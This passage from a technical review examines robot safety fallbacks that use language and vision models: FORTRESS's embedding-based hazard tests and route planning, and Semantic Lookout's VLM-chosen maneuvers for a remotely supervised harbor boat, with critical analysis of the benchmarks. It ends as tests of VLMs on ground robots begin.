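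A second model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1, receives a description of the surroundings, and an image if it can process one. It returns a list of possible dangers in a few words each, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". Ganai and colleagues call these failure modes, although most name a hazard rather than something the robot does. They compare this step to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a long-established procedure in which engineers list the ways a system could fail. Hodge and colleagues observe that traditional safety assurance requires most of the safety knowledge in advance. FORTRESS also requires this, but a model can supply the knowledge for a new place within seconds.

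### Turning a danger into a fast test

For each danger $\phi$ on the list, FORTRESS embeds the name as a vector $e_\phi$. It also embeds $N$ descriptions of safe scenes from the robot's records. It then measures how far each description $e$ lies from the danger:

$$d(e, e_\phi) = 1 - \frac{e^\top e_\phi}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert e_\phi \rVert}$$

Ganai and colleagues write this quantity as "sim", but it is one minus the cosine similarity, which makes it a distance. A low value means a description is close in meaning to the danger.

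The threshold comes from the safe descriptions alone:

$$\Delta_\phi = \sup\left\{ \delta : \left|\{\, i : d(e_i, e_\phi) \ge \delta \,\}\right| \ge (1-\alpha) N \right\}$$

This is the largest distance that at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the safe descriptions reach or exceed. To test a position $x$, the system lists the objects within a radius $l_\phi$ of it, embeds the list as $e_x$ and calculates

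$$\theta_\phi(x) = \Delta_\phi - d(e_x, e_\phi)$$

A positive score means that the place is unsafe, because its description is closer to the danger than almost all the safe descriptions are.

The example of a ladder on a building site shows how the method works. Ganai and colleagues don't publish its distances, so the numbers below are invented. The danger is "Worker Injury", the first five descriptions are the safe records, and $\alpha = 0.1$. At least 90% of the five safe distances must reach the threshold, which means all five must, so $\Delta_\phi$ is the smallest, 0.55.

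| Description | Distance from "Worker Injury" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| box | 0.80 | −0.25 |
| paint can | 0.76 | −0.21 |
| paper scraps | 0.74 | −0.19 |
| ladder | 0.62 | −0.07 |
| person | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| person on a ladder (new) | 0.48 | +0.07 |

The ladder and the person each pass, but the system flags the person on the ladder, even though no such scene was in the records. With $\alpha = 0.2$, only four of the five distances would have to reach the threshold, so the threshold would rise to 0.62 and the system would also flag an ordinary person.

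Ganai and colleagues saw the same pattern when they walked a real four-legged robot, an ANYmal, around a room under construction. The robot did not flag a ladder or a person separately, but it did flag a person on a ladder, whom it might have knocked off. As with the truck carrying traffic lights, the text has to say how the objects are related. If the object detector reported only "person" and "ladder" at the same spot, a worker carrying a folded ladder would get the same description as a worker standing on one.

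The calibration uses no dangerous examples and changes no model weights, so the method is zero-shot. It controls false alarms separately for each danger, however, and a place counts as unsafe if it fails any one test. With ten dangers and $\alpha = 0.05$, up to half of all safe places could fail, or about 40% if the tests were independent:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The rates in the experiments were often much lower, but an engineer who lengthens the list would generally need to reduce $\alpha$. The calibration also doesn't guarantee how many real dangers the tests will catch, because it uses no examples of them.

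### Planning around the unsafe places

Physical safety filters can prevent collisions but cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in context, as *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out, while models that can reason about such dangers are too slow to control motion. FORTRESS connects the two by giving the planner its danger scores in the same form as a collision test. The planner looks for a route $\tau$ whose worst point is as safe as possible:

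$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \; \max_{h} \; \max_{x \in \tau} \; \theta_h(x)$$

Here $h$ runs over all the listed dangers and physical collision. The route must start at the robot's current position, obey its equations of motion, and end in a small region around the fallback site where the robot can stay. If the worst score on the best route is zero or less, that route passes every test. The scores for different dangers have no common scale, so the sign of a score is more informative than its size.

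In practice, the system finds an approximate solution with a rapidly exploring random tree, which grows many short path segments from the starting point and discards those that enter an unsafe place. A separate controller then follows the path. If no safe path to a site exists, the planner tries another site and, if necessary, another strategy. It can also record which danger blocked each attempt, so engineers can see why the robot found no safe path.

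The planner checks points along the route, and a straight segment between two safe points could still cut across the edge of an unsafe area. Ganai and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the points are close enough together. Suppose the robot must stay at least $l$ from an object, the controller may stray from the path by up to $\eta$, and the planner keeps its points at least $l + \eta'$ away, where $\eta' > \eta$. By Pythagoras, the spacing $s$ must satisfy

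$$\left(\frac{s}{2}\right)^2 + (l+\eta)^2 < (l+\eta')^2$$

(The published proof has $\eta$ and $\eta'$ swapped in this inequality, but its final result is correct.) With the real drone's collision distance of 10 cm, an assumed error of 5 cm and a margin of 10 cm, the points could be up to 26 cm apart. The drone's planner used a spacing of 10 cm. Like AESOP's theorem, the proof assumes that the danger tests are right.

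### How accurate the tests are

Ganai and colleagues wrote synthetic descriptions of safe and dangerous scenes for a cargo boat and a self-driving taxi, and collected real ones with the ANYmal. They tested eight embedding models and published detailed scores for three. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini directly whether each scene was safe. The table gives balanced accuracies, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

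| Method | Boat | Vehicle | ANYmal | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI embeddings, about 10 dangers | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2 embeddings, about 10 dangers | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI embeddings, about 10 dangers | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Voyage AI embeddings, "Safe" only | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2 embeddings, "Safe" only | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
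| OpenAI embeddings, "Safe" only | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini, prompted | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The best embedding model beat all three prompted models on every dataset, which is the basis for the claim that FORTRESS is more accurate than prompting. But a different embedding model was best each time. Voyage AI, the best in the boat test, scored 0.73 on the ANYmal, and OpenAI, the best in the vehicle test, scored 0.66, both well below o3-mini and o4-mini. An engineer would have needed labeled examples of the dangers to know that Qwen2 was the right choice there, and the method is supposed to make such examples unnecessary. On average, only Voyage AI did better than o3-mini, and only by 0.02.

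Even the comparison on the ANYmal, where Qwen2 scored 0.90 and o3-mini 0.87, may mean very little. The prompted models' FPRs there were 0.60, 0.20 and 0.30, which could come from a test with only ten safe descriptions, while Qwen2's FPR of 0.02 would require at least 40. If the prompted models were tested on only ten, an error on one of them would change balanced accuracy by 0.05, more than the 0.03 difference between Qwen2 and o3-mini.

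The models also made different kinds of errors. Qwen2 missed 18% of the dangerous descriptions, o3-mini missed 5% and o4-mini missed none. When a robot is choosing an escape route, a false alarm usually forces it to take a detour, or at worst leaves it without a route, while a missed danger can send it into a fire. By that standard, o3-mini's results look at least as good as Qwen2's.

The prompted models also had less information, as in AESOP's comparison with GPT-4, because they received neither the safe records nor the list of dangers. This probably did the most harm to GPT-4o, which called 77% of the safe vehicle scenes unsafe. All three models date from 2024 and 2025 and have successors.

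In the "Safe" rows, the system compared each description with the single word "Safe" and flagged those that were too far from it. Almost all of these scores are close to chance, so the embeddings need specific dangers to compare with. AESOP's detector would have been a stronger baseline, and without it the table doesn't show how much the danger names add to the safe records.

### Why the choice of embedding model matters so much

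*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that embedding models learn different notions of similarity depending on their training task, so no single model is best for every use. For example, a model trained to match questions with passages might not place "cables on the floor" close to "Entanglement".

The wording around a description can matter too. FORTRESS puts each list of objects into a paragraph about the robot and its job, with a different paragraph for each robot. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) measured how embedding models' scores vary with the wording of their instructions. Scores typically varied by 2–6%, but by 30–45% for some combinations of model and task. The different paragraphs might therefore explain part of the change in ranking from boat to ANYmal, although Ganai and colleagues didn't test this by varying the wording.

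The distance formula is a less likely cause. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that cosine similarity does worse than some alternatives when a model's embeddings vary mainly in a few directions, but that most models trained for similarity don't have this problem. Ganai and colleagues tried the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for uneven variation, and saw no significant improvement.

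In a simple test in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embedding models failed to rank options correctly by their similarity to a sentence when one of the options involved a negation. Lists of detected objects rarely contain the word "not", but adding phrases such as "no people on the roof" could make a safe roof look more like "Near Human".

These results concern speed more than size or distillation. Qwen2 has 7 billion parameters, and the makers of the other two models in the table don't disclose theirs. The eight models included MPNet and the even smaller MiniLM, which has 22 million parameters and was distilled from a larger language model, but Ganai and colleagues don't single out either as accurate. Multilingual-E5, with 560 million parameters, sometimes did very well on the drone descriptions, so a model doesn't need billions of parameters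 for this job.

### What preparation saves

Ganai and colleagues timed each step during tests on a real quadrotor with a Jetson Nano, a small onboard computer.

| Step | When it runs | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo marks fallback sites | before the alarm | 5.82 s | 0.13 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash lists dangers | before the alarm | 3.68 s | 0.33 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 lists dangers | before the alarm | 12.76 s | 1.22 s |
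| Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists dangers | before the alarm | 15.65 s | 0.51 s |
| Calibration, Voyage AI embeddings | before the alarm | 3.91 s | 0.08 s |
| Calibration, OpenAI embeddings | before the alarm | 5.43 s | 0.19 s |
| Danger tests | after the alarm | 0.011 s | 0.006 s |
| Route planning | after the alarm | 1.28 s | 0.55 s |

Preparation needs only one model from each group, so it takes about 13 to 27 s if the steps run one after another. After an alarm, the robot needs about 1.3 s. A drone moving at 2.5 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, and AESOP's planner took only 0.023 s, though Ganai and colleagues call the 1.3 s delay instantaneous. A hovering drone can easily wait that long, but a car in traffic may not be able to.

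Asking GPT-4o about a scene took 0.49 s on average, which is less than the planning time. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini took 3.23 s and 2.68 s. Prompting is impractical because a planner has to check many places. A hundred separate questions to GPT-4o would take 49 s, while a hundred embedding tests would take about 1.1 s if each takes 0.011 s. The 0.011 s is surprisingly low, however, because MPNet alone took 0.028 s on AESOP's more powerful computer, and the quadrotor used OpenAI's embedding model, which runs in the cloud. It may cover only the comparison of stored embeddings, in which case a description the robot hasn't embedded before would take longer.

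Answers prepared in advance can also go out of date. At 2.5 m/s, a drone flies about 15 m while Molmo marks the sites and 34 to 67 m during the full preparation. A roof that was empty when Molmo marked it might have people on it when the alarm comes. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which a robot applies a correct safety rule to outdated evidence. FORTRESS reduces the risk by running the danger tests on what the robot detects after the alarm. The list of dangers should stay valid for longer, since it describes a type of place and not its current contents.

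### Rooftops in simulation and in the laboratory

Ganai and colleagues used CARLA to simulate a drone above a city where some roofs had people, fire trucks, cars or traffic cones on them. The alarm had already sounded, and the drone had to land on a roof. It had to stay 2 m from physical objects and 4 m from anything the tests flagged. Object detectors are unreliable from far away, so the drone flew at most 7.5 m before it looked again and replanned.

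FORTRESS produced a safe and successful plan more than 90% of the time. It failed to find one only when every roof had something unsafe on it. Ganai and colleagues compared it with two adapted systems that used the same planner and Molmo's landing sites:

- The version based on AESOP avoided collisions but didn't test for other dangers, so it planned routes close to a fire truck and a rooftop party.
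- The version of Safe-Lang, a system in which people tell a robot in words what to avoid, kept 4 m from every detected object and often found no route at all.

The comparison shows that a robot benefits from distinguishing dangerous objects from harmless ones. It is weaker evidence about the original systems, because each adapted version lacked its main source of information about danger. The original AESOP flies only to regions that engineers have approved, and the original Safe-Lang relies on a person to say which objects matter.

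The real quadrotor flew over five model buildings. One was on fire, one had a ladder and caution tape, one had two parked vehicles, one was empty and one had a roof garden. The drone landed on the garden. The empty roof was also safe, but it seems to have been too close to a dangerous one. The drone had to keep 1.5 m away from every danger, and Ganai and colleagues added another 0.5 m when they checked the landing sites. The flight shows that the parts work together, but it was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate, and it relied on a motion-capture system to track the drone's position.

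The margin was the same for every danger, although a fire with drifting smoke probably calls for more room than a parked car. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions adjust the margin to the situation. In a simple simulation, the planner did respond to moving hazards. When a skydiver and a falling box came down near the intended landing site, it switched from landing on the ground to landing on a building.

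### A danger that nobody listed

FORTRESS assumes that dangerous scenes may vary endlessly but mostly fall into a few general types. To test this, Ganai and colleagues had several models list up to 50 dangers for a drone in a city and measured how well the resulting tests separated safe descriptions from dangerous ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous description scores as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one. AUROC generally rose and then leveled off as the lists grew. With OpenAI's and Voyage AI's embeddings, it exceeded 0.9, higher than with a handwritten list.

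This is encouraging, but a published prompt gives five examples, among them "Low Visibility" and "High Temperature", and the first five items in Llama 4 Scout's answer repeat them almost word for word. The researchers also wrote the dangerous descriptions, so the experiment measures whether a model can anticipate dangers that people had already thought of. The ANYmal test has the same weakness. Claude's list included "Entanglement", "Chemical Spill" and "Worker Injury", and the researchers later placed cables, a mock toxic spill and a person on a ladder in the room. They describe no staged danger outside the list.

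Several safety researchers doubt that lists can be complete. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that self-driving cars may face a very large number of extremely rare hazards. General names partly address this, because "High Temperature" covers both a burning roof and a hot exhaust without anyone having to foresee either. But some problems have no such name. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) argues that engineers cannot anticipate all rare cases, especially those that don't correspond to a meaningful situation, such as a change in a small patch of an image. FORTRESS's prompt also tells the model to leave out faults in the drone itself.

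*ARGOS* (2026) argues that listing hazards in advance fails for robots that take open-ended instructions, since each instruction can create new risks. A drone that only has to land faces less of this problem than a household robot. Models may also overlook the circumstances that make an event dangerous. In *SAFARI* (2026), language models analyzing driving hazards often identified the main malfunction but left out details such as a slippery surface or a curve in the road.

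If a danger isn't on the list or close in meaning to anything on it, FORTRESS treats its location as safe, however strange the danger is. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that can detect such gaps. It stores risk judgements for pairs of objects near a robot arm, and retrieved eight of them in under 0.02 ms. When the researchers removed the judgement for a hot soldering iron and a power drill, the system detected that it was missing and queried a language model, which took about 2.1 s. FORTRESS can't detect a gap this way, because it can calculate a distance between any description and any danger. A possible remedy is to avoid places that resemble neither a listed danger nor a safe record. This would take only one more comparison, but Ganai and colleagues didn't test it.

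FORTRESS also needs a separate runtime monitor to decide when to abandon the original plan. Ganai and colleagues assume that the robot has one and don't test one in their experiments. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats monitoring and recovery as separate jobs too. The danger tests are fast enough to check the robot's normal route as well, but even at Qwen2's false positive rate of 0.02, two checks a second would produce 144 false alarms an hour, and the tests would still miss dangers that aren't on the list. A novelty detector like AESOP's could catch some of those, and *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses that detector on a boat purely to raise the alarm. But FORTRESS could still plan an escape route through an unlisted danger, even if the detector had raised the alarm over it.

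## Choosing a safe maneuver for a harbor boat

AESOP and FORTRESS both require the robot to reach safety on its own. A remotely supervised boat has a person ashore who can take over, so its fallback only has to keep the boat safe until that person does. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) built Semantic Lookout for that interval. After an alarm, a VLM picks one short maneuver from a set of candidates. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, they also timed 21 combinations of model and settings on the same 40 harbor scenes, which directly measures how much scene understanding is lost by using a faster model.

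### How long a person needs to take over

An operator has to notice an alarm, work out what is happening and get to the controls. Christensen and colleagues cite Shyshova and colleagues (2024), who expected takeovers to last more than 20 s even in simplified scenarios, based on an experiment on highly automated inland vessels. A survey-based study of merchant ships by Wróbel and colleagues (2025) suggests that operators may need minutes, partly because they have to walk to the controls. Veitch and colleagues (2024) found that operators did worse with three vessels than with one, and that their performance also depended on whether they had 20 s or 60 s to respond.

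The test boat, milliAmpere1, is a 5 m research vessel that normally travels at 2 knots, or about 21 m in 20 s.

Christensen and colleagues also based their design partly on a 2024 draft of the MASS Code, a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the organization adopted the code in May 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument, effective 1 July. It expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. Maritime Commons' *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), a post on a US Coast Guard blog, confirms the July 2026 effective date.

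The final text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). It keeps the main provisions behind Semantic Lookout:

- An autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within its operational design domain.
- A ship that leaves its operational envelope, the limits for the ship as a whole, should enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operators.
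- The navigation system should not be able to change the voyage plan without approval from the master, the person in charge of the ship.
- An operator should be able to take control immediately.

The draft called for an override "at all times". The final text drops that phrase and calls for an override from any location that can control navigation. It also calls for operators to have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation.

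The code applies to cargo ships under the main convention on safety at sea, so it doesn't cover this boat. However, IMO invites governments to apply it to ships under 500 gross tonnage where practicable. Semantic Lookout also fits two provisions imperfectly. If a camera system leaves its design domain but the ship as a whole can still operate within its envelope, the code treats this only as a "degraded state", so an unfamiliar flag might not call for a fallback. The code also says that engineers should define the fallback response in advance and be able to test it, but Semantic Lookout computes new paths from each image and lets a VLM choose among them. Christensen and colleagues regard this type of maneuver as pre-approved, but a regulator might not accept that without much more testing.

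### From the alarm to the joystick

After an alarm, the system takes one frame from the boat's forward camera and proceeds in five steps:

1. A segmentation network called eWaSR labels every pixel as water or not water.
2. The system generates short, straight paths from the bow and projects them onto the image. It keeps a path only if every visible point on it lies on water and at least 40 pixels from anything else.
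3. It selects up to 15 paths with widely spaced endpoints and draws them on the image with numbers. Number 0 stands for station-keeping, in which the boat holds its position.
4. The VLM receives this image and written instructions, with no examples. It returns what it sees, why that matters and what to do, in at most 15 words each, along with a path number and a confidence score. The instructions tell it to prefer 0 when uncertain.
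5. The boat follows the chosen path at 1 knot, or holds its position, until the operator takes over or the alarm clears.

The distance check in the second step is

$$D(\mathbf{u}) = \min_{\mathbf{q}\,:\,W(\mathbf{q})=0} \lVert \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{q} \rVert \ge 40$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is a pixel on the path and $W(\mathbf{q}) = 0$ means that pixel $\mathbf{q}$ is not water. Forty pixels correspond to a much shorter distance near the boat than far away, so the margin is thinnest close to the hull. Christensen and colleagues suggest that a production system should measure real distances with radar, lidar or stereo cameras.

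The system fixes the paths' positions in the harbor when the alarm sounds, so a slow answer doesn't shift them. But the scene can change before the answer arrives, and the system chooses only once per alarm. It also assumes that the boat starts from rest. A boat still moving at 2 knots would travel about 6 m while GPT-4.1 produced its answer, and 61 m with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

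If the model times out or returns an unusable answer, or if no path passes the water check, the boat holds its position and notifies the operator. AESOP had no such rule for late answers. The rule also covers a lost connection, which matters because the models run in the cloud and the IMO code calls for a fallback when connectivity is lost. However, holding position is a poor default when the boat is next to a fire.

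The joystick always works, but the operator gains full control gradually. The boat's thrusters receive the command

$$\tau_d = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_m + (0.5 + 0.5\alpha)\,\tau_h$$

where $\tau_m$ is the automatic command, $\tau_h$ is the joystick command, and $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 once the operator moves the joystick. Suppose the automatic system commands full thrust ahead and the operator pulls full astern. At first the result is half thrust ahead. The two commands cancel when $\alpha$ reaches one third, and only then does the thrust reverse. Whether this counts as taking control "immediately" depends on how long the transition lasts.

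### Forty scenes and a language model as judge

The test set has ten scenes each of a fire, a diver flag, a person in the water and a custom sign, such as one marking a restricted area. The diver flag is an internationally recognized signal that divers may be below. The flags and people were real, but Christensen and colleagues used an image-editing model to add the fires and signs to real photographs.

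Every model answered three times per scene. GPT-5, at its low reasoning setting, then compared each written answer with a short description of the correct one by a person. It didn't see the image, the chosen path or the name of the model's provider. It scored three parts from 0 to 1, which combine into an awareness score:

$$\text{awareness} = 0.5 \times \text{hazard} + 0.25 \times \text{implication} + 0.25 \times \text{action}$$

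A vague answer can still score fairly well. An answer earns 0.5 each for noticing an unclear marker, mentioning a general risk and giving a safe but vague action under the scoring instructions, so "unknown marker, possible danger, proceed carefully" could score about 0.5 without mentioning divers.

The table shows the mean awareness score and response time for GPT-5 and its two smaller versions at four reasoning settings.

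| Model | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 (7 s) | 0.85 (17 s) | 0.87 (30 s) | 0.87 (59 s) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 (7 s) | 0.81 (10 s) | 0.82 (19 s) | 0.84 (48 s) |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.36 (5 s) | 0.48 (10 s) | 0.52 (13 s) | 0.59 (27 s) |

GPT-4.1, which has no such settings, scored 0.83 in 5.7 s. GPT-4.1 and the four settings of GPT-5 form the top of what Christensen and colleagues call the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on both speed and awareness. Google's best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.77 in 15.6 s. Claude Sonnet 4 was the fastest model at 4.5 s but scored only 0.51.

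GPT-4.1 thus achieved about 96% of the top score in a tenth of the time. If an operator takes over after 20 s, GPT-4.1 leaves about 14 s for the maneuver and GPT-5 at the low setting leaves about 3 s. At the medium and high settings, GPT-5 would answer after the operator already had control. The slowest settings make sense only if the operator needs a minute or more to take over.

### Does the faster model really lose so little?

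The difference between GPT-4.1 and the top score is 0.036, and each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.063. If the two errors were independent, the interval for the difference would be

$$0.036 \pm \sqrt{0.063^2 + 0.063^2} \approx 0.036 \pm 0.089$$

GPT-4.1 could therefore be up to 0.05 better or 0.13 worse. The uncertainty for these scenes is probably smaller because both models were tested on the same images. But all 40 scenes come from one harbor and show only four kinds of anomaly, so the interval is weak evidence about other places.

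The average also hides a large difference between the anomalies.

| Model and setting | Fire | Custom sign | Person in water | Diver flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

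On fires, nearly every fast model did as well as the slowest one. The diver flags account for more than half of the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 at the high setting, and for about 80% of the gap between GPT-5 at the minimal setting and GPT-5 at the high setting. GPT-4.1 scored 0.53 on the flags, barely above what a vague warning could score. Its score hardly varied between scenes (±0.016), so it probably gave much the same warning each time.

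Fast models retained most of the awareness largely because half of the scenes, the edited ones with fires and signs, were easy for them. On the 20 unedited scenes, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.71, GPT-5 at the minimal setting 0.69 and GPT-5 at the high setting 0.76. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that editing may have made the fires and signs easier to spot, but they attribute most of the difference between the two halves to the small size and rarity of the cues in the unedited scenes. Models often mistook flags and distant swimmers for buoys or clutter. The flags in these scenes also flew from a blue buoy, which is unusual.

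The judge is another weakness. GPT-5 at the low setting graded both its own answers and its competitors', and the five highest-ranked models all came from the same company as the judge. Hiding the provider's name doesn't stop a judge from favoring answers worded like its own. This bias couldn't plausibly explain Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.07 on the flags, but it might explain differences of a few hundredths. Christensen and colleagues don't report how well the judge's scores agree with human graders' scores.

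These results support using less reasoning much more than using a smaller model. GPT-5 is fast at the minimal setting even though it is the full-size model. Nano, the smallest version, took 27 s at the high setting and still scored well below what GPT-5 achieved in 7 s. At the minimal setting, nano wasn't much faster than GPT-5, presumably because the answers are short and much of the delay comes from the network and from processing the image. Raising the setting from minimal to high also helped the smaller versions more, adding 0.23 to nano's score, 0.10 to mini's and only 0.03 to GPT-5's.

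The experiment provides no evidence about distillation, because Christensen and colleagues don't say whether any of the fast models learned from a larger one.

### A good description and a poor choice of path

The awareness score does not account for which path the model chose, although that choice determines how the boat moves. To evaluate these choices, Christensen and colleagues asked at least 11 people per scene to mark every acceptable option and one best option. An option counted as acceptable if 60% of the raters marked it. Up to three options could count as best if each had at least a quarter of the raters' votes and at least half as many as the leading option. Each model again answered three times, and the majority answer was used. If there was no majority, the boat would hold its position.

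The simple rules in the table ignore what the scene means. They use the same candidate paths and take almost no time.

| Method | Acceptable choice | Best choice | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | 0.68 | 0.48 | 17 s |
| GPT-5, minimal | 0.60 | 0.40 | 7 s |
| GPT-5, high | 0.55 | 0.43 | 59 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 6 s |
| Always hold position | 0.45 | 0.38 | about 0 s |
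| Path furthest to starboard | 0.50 | 0.13 | about 0 s |
| Path closest to current heading | 0.13 | 0.00 | about 0 s |

GPT-4.1 had the same scores as the rule of always holding position, both overall and for each of the four anomalies, so it almost certainly chose to hold position in nearly every scene. GPT-5 nano also matched the rule's overall score in all four of its settings. GPT-4.1's descriptions might still help an operator, but its choices of maneuver were no better than always holding position. The claim that fast models keep most of the ability therefore holds for describing the scene, but only some of the fastest models choose maneuvers better than a simple rule.

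GPT-5 at the low reasoning setting chose an acceptable maneuver in 27 of the 40 scenes, compared with 18 for holding position and 20 for the starboard rule. This is encouraging, but it was the best of 21 configurations tested on the same scenes, so luck probably contributed. At the high setting, GPT-5 chose acceptably in only 22 scenes, although there is no obvious reason why more reasoning should make the choices worse. The prompt's wording also affected the results. When Christensen and colleagues removed the instruction to prefer 0 under uncertainty, GPT-5's share of acceptable choices at the minimal setting rose from 0.60 to 0.68, while its share of best choices fell from 0.40 to 0.36.

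No simple rule worked for every anomaly. The starboard rule was acceptable in 70% of the flag scenes and 70% of the scenes with a person in the water, more than any model, but in only 10% of the sign scenes. Holding position was acceptable in 70% of the sign scenes and 10% of the flag scenes. A combined rule that held position for fires and signs, and otherwise took the starboard path, would have been acceptable in 27 scenes, the same as the best model. But it would have matched the best choice in only 13 scenes, while the model did so in 19. The combined rule benefits from hindsight and still needs something to identify the hazard. Even so, its results suggest that a VLM might be nearly as useful if it only named the hazard and a tested rule selected the maneuver.

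### Moving away from a fire

For the ten fire scenes, Christensen and colleagues simulated the boat moving at 1 knot along the path that GPT-5 chose at the low setting. They marked the fire's position by hand and measured how much the boat's distance from the fire changed. Positive numbers mean the boat moved away.

| Method | After 10 s | After 30 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | −0.3 m | +1.1 m | +3.5 m |
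| Hold position | 0.0 m | 0.0 m | 0.0 m |
| Path furthest to starboard | −2.6 m | −2.9 m | −2.9 m |
| Path closest to current heading | −4.0 m | −4.3 m | −4.3 m |

The model clearly did better than the two rules that kept the boat moving, both of which brought it closer to the fire. Its advantage over holding position is less certain. After 60 s, one scene accounted for 19.5 m, more than half of the total gain, and the other nine averaged about 1.7 m. During the first 10 s, the boat moved slightly toward the fire on average.

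The test starts timing when the boat begins to move, so it excludes the 17 s the model needs to answer. With a takeover after 20 s, the boat would have moved for only about 3 s, too short for any benefit to appear. The candidate paths also limit any model's performance, because they all lead forward into the camera's view. A boat facing a fire may need to reverse, but the system never offers that option.

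### An alarm that takes a second or more

These experiments all start after the alarm has been raised. In a separate test, Christensen and colleagues adapted AESOP's embedding detector to raise the alarm. GPT-4o describes each camera image in one sentence, and a text embedding model compares that sentence with descriptions of 1,000 normal images from a public set of ship photographs. The alarm threshold was again the 95th percentile of the leave-one-out scores.

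The detector flagged all ten edited anomalies, such as a burning dock, ice sheets and floating containers, and wrongly flagged about 4% of 100 normal images. With only ten anomalies, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. The test included no diver flags. The detector might well miss them, because GPT-4o scored only 0.39 on the flag scenes.

The detector ran 0.5 to 1 times a second, including the call to the cloud, while AESOP's took about 0.05 s on the quadrotor's own computer. GPT-4.1 answered in under 6 s, so running the detector first saves much less time on the boat than it did on the quadrotor. A false positive rate of 0.04 would produce 72 to 144 false alarms an hour on each boat, or 720 to 1,440 for an operator who supervises ten. Each would interrupt the boat and the operator.

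### Five runs on the water

Christensen and colleagues then ran the system on the real boat with five people, who controlled it from shore over a 5G link. Three of them had no boating experience, and none had driven a vessel remotely. The hazard was a diver flag on a blue buoy. The researchers triggered the alarm by hand. They used GPT-5 at the medium setting because it had done well on the flags, and it took about 30 s to answer. In the run they describe in detail, it recognized the flag, inferred that divers might be nearby and chose a path through the middle of the channel, away from the buoy. All five people took over safely and steered the boat to the nearest dock.

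The runs show that the model, the boat's controller and the joystick work together. They don't test the embedding alarm or measure how long a takeover lasts. Under the test protocol, each person came to the controls only after the model had answered and the boat had begun its maneuver, so the 30 s delay never affected them.

In interviews afterwards, several participants said they couldn't tell whether the boat was acting by itself or only suggesting a maneuver. They found the model's explanations too long to read under pressure, despite the 15-word limits, and those who watched the camera often missed the information on the map. Christensen and colleagues recommend that the display always show who is in control, and that it mark the hazard and the boat's intended path directly on the camera image.

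## Off-the-shelf models tested on ground robots and robot arms

The boat's models did best on harbor scenes where the danger comes from what the scene contains and is visible in a single image, such as a fire on a dock. A robot in a corridor or an arm above a table often faces danger that depends on position or motion, such as how near a person is, what the gripper is about to touch, or whether a cup will slip in the next second. In 2026, several groups tested whether models not adapted to robots could judge either kind of danger.

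### Three robots among people

Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, replayed 25 recordings from three ground robots to three open VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The results therefore apply to small models, not to fast or distilled ones. The researchers labeled every frame by distance, using different limits for each robot.

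| Robot | Frames | Unsafe | Potentially unsafe | Unsafe frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRoN, indoors among people | 16,862 | bumper contact, or a person within 0.6 m | proximity signal, or a person within 1.2 m | 211 |
| TIAGo, indoors | 9,249 | obstacle within 0.35 m | obstacle within 0.80 m | 962 |
| CrowdBot, outdoors in crowds | 8,801 | person or obstacle within 0.5 m | within 1.2 m | 246 |

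The prompt described the three states in words and gave no examples. It left out the distances because they would have revealed the labeling rule. Each model received between 2 and 32 recent camera frames, in steps of two, either alone or with text about the robot's speed (from odometry) and the obstacles around it (from LiDAR, a laser scanner). There were 96 combinations of model, input type and number of frames.

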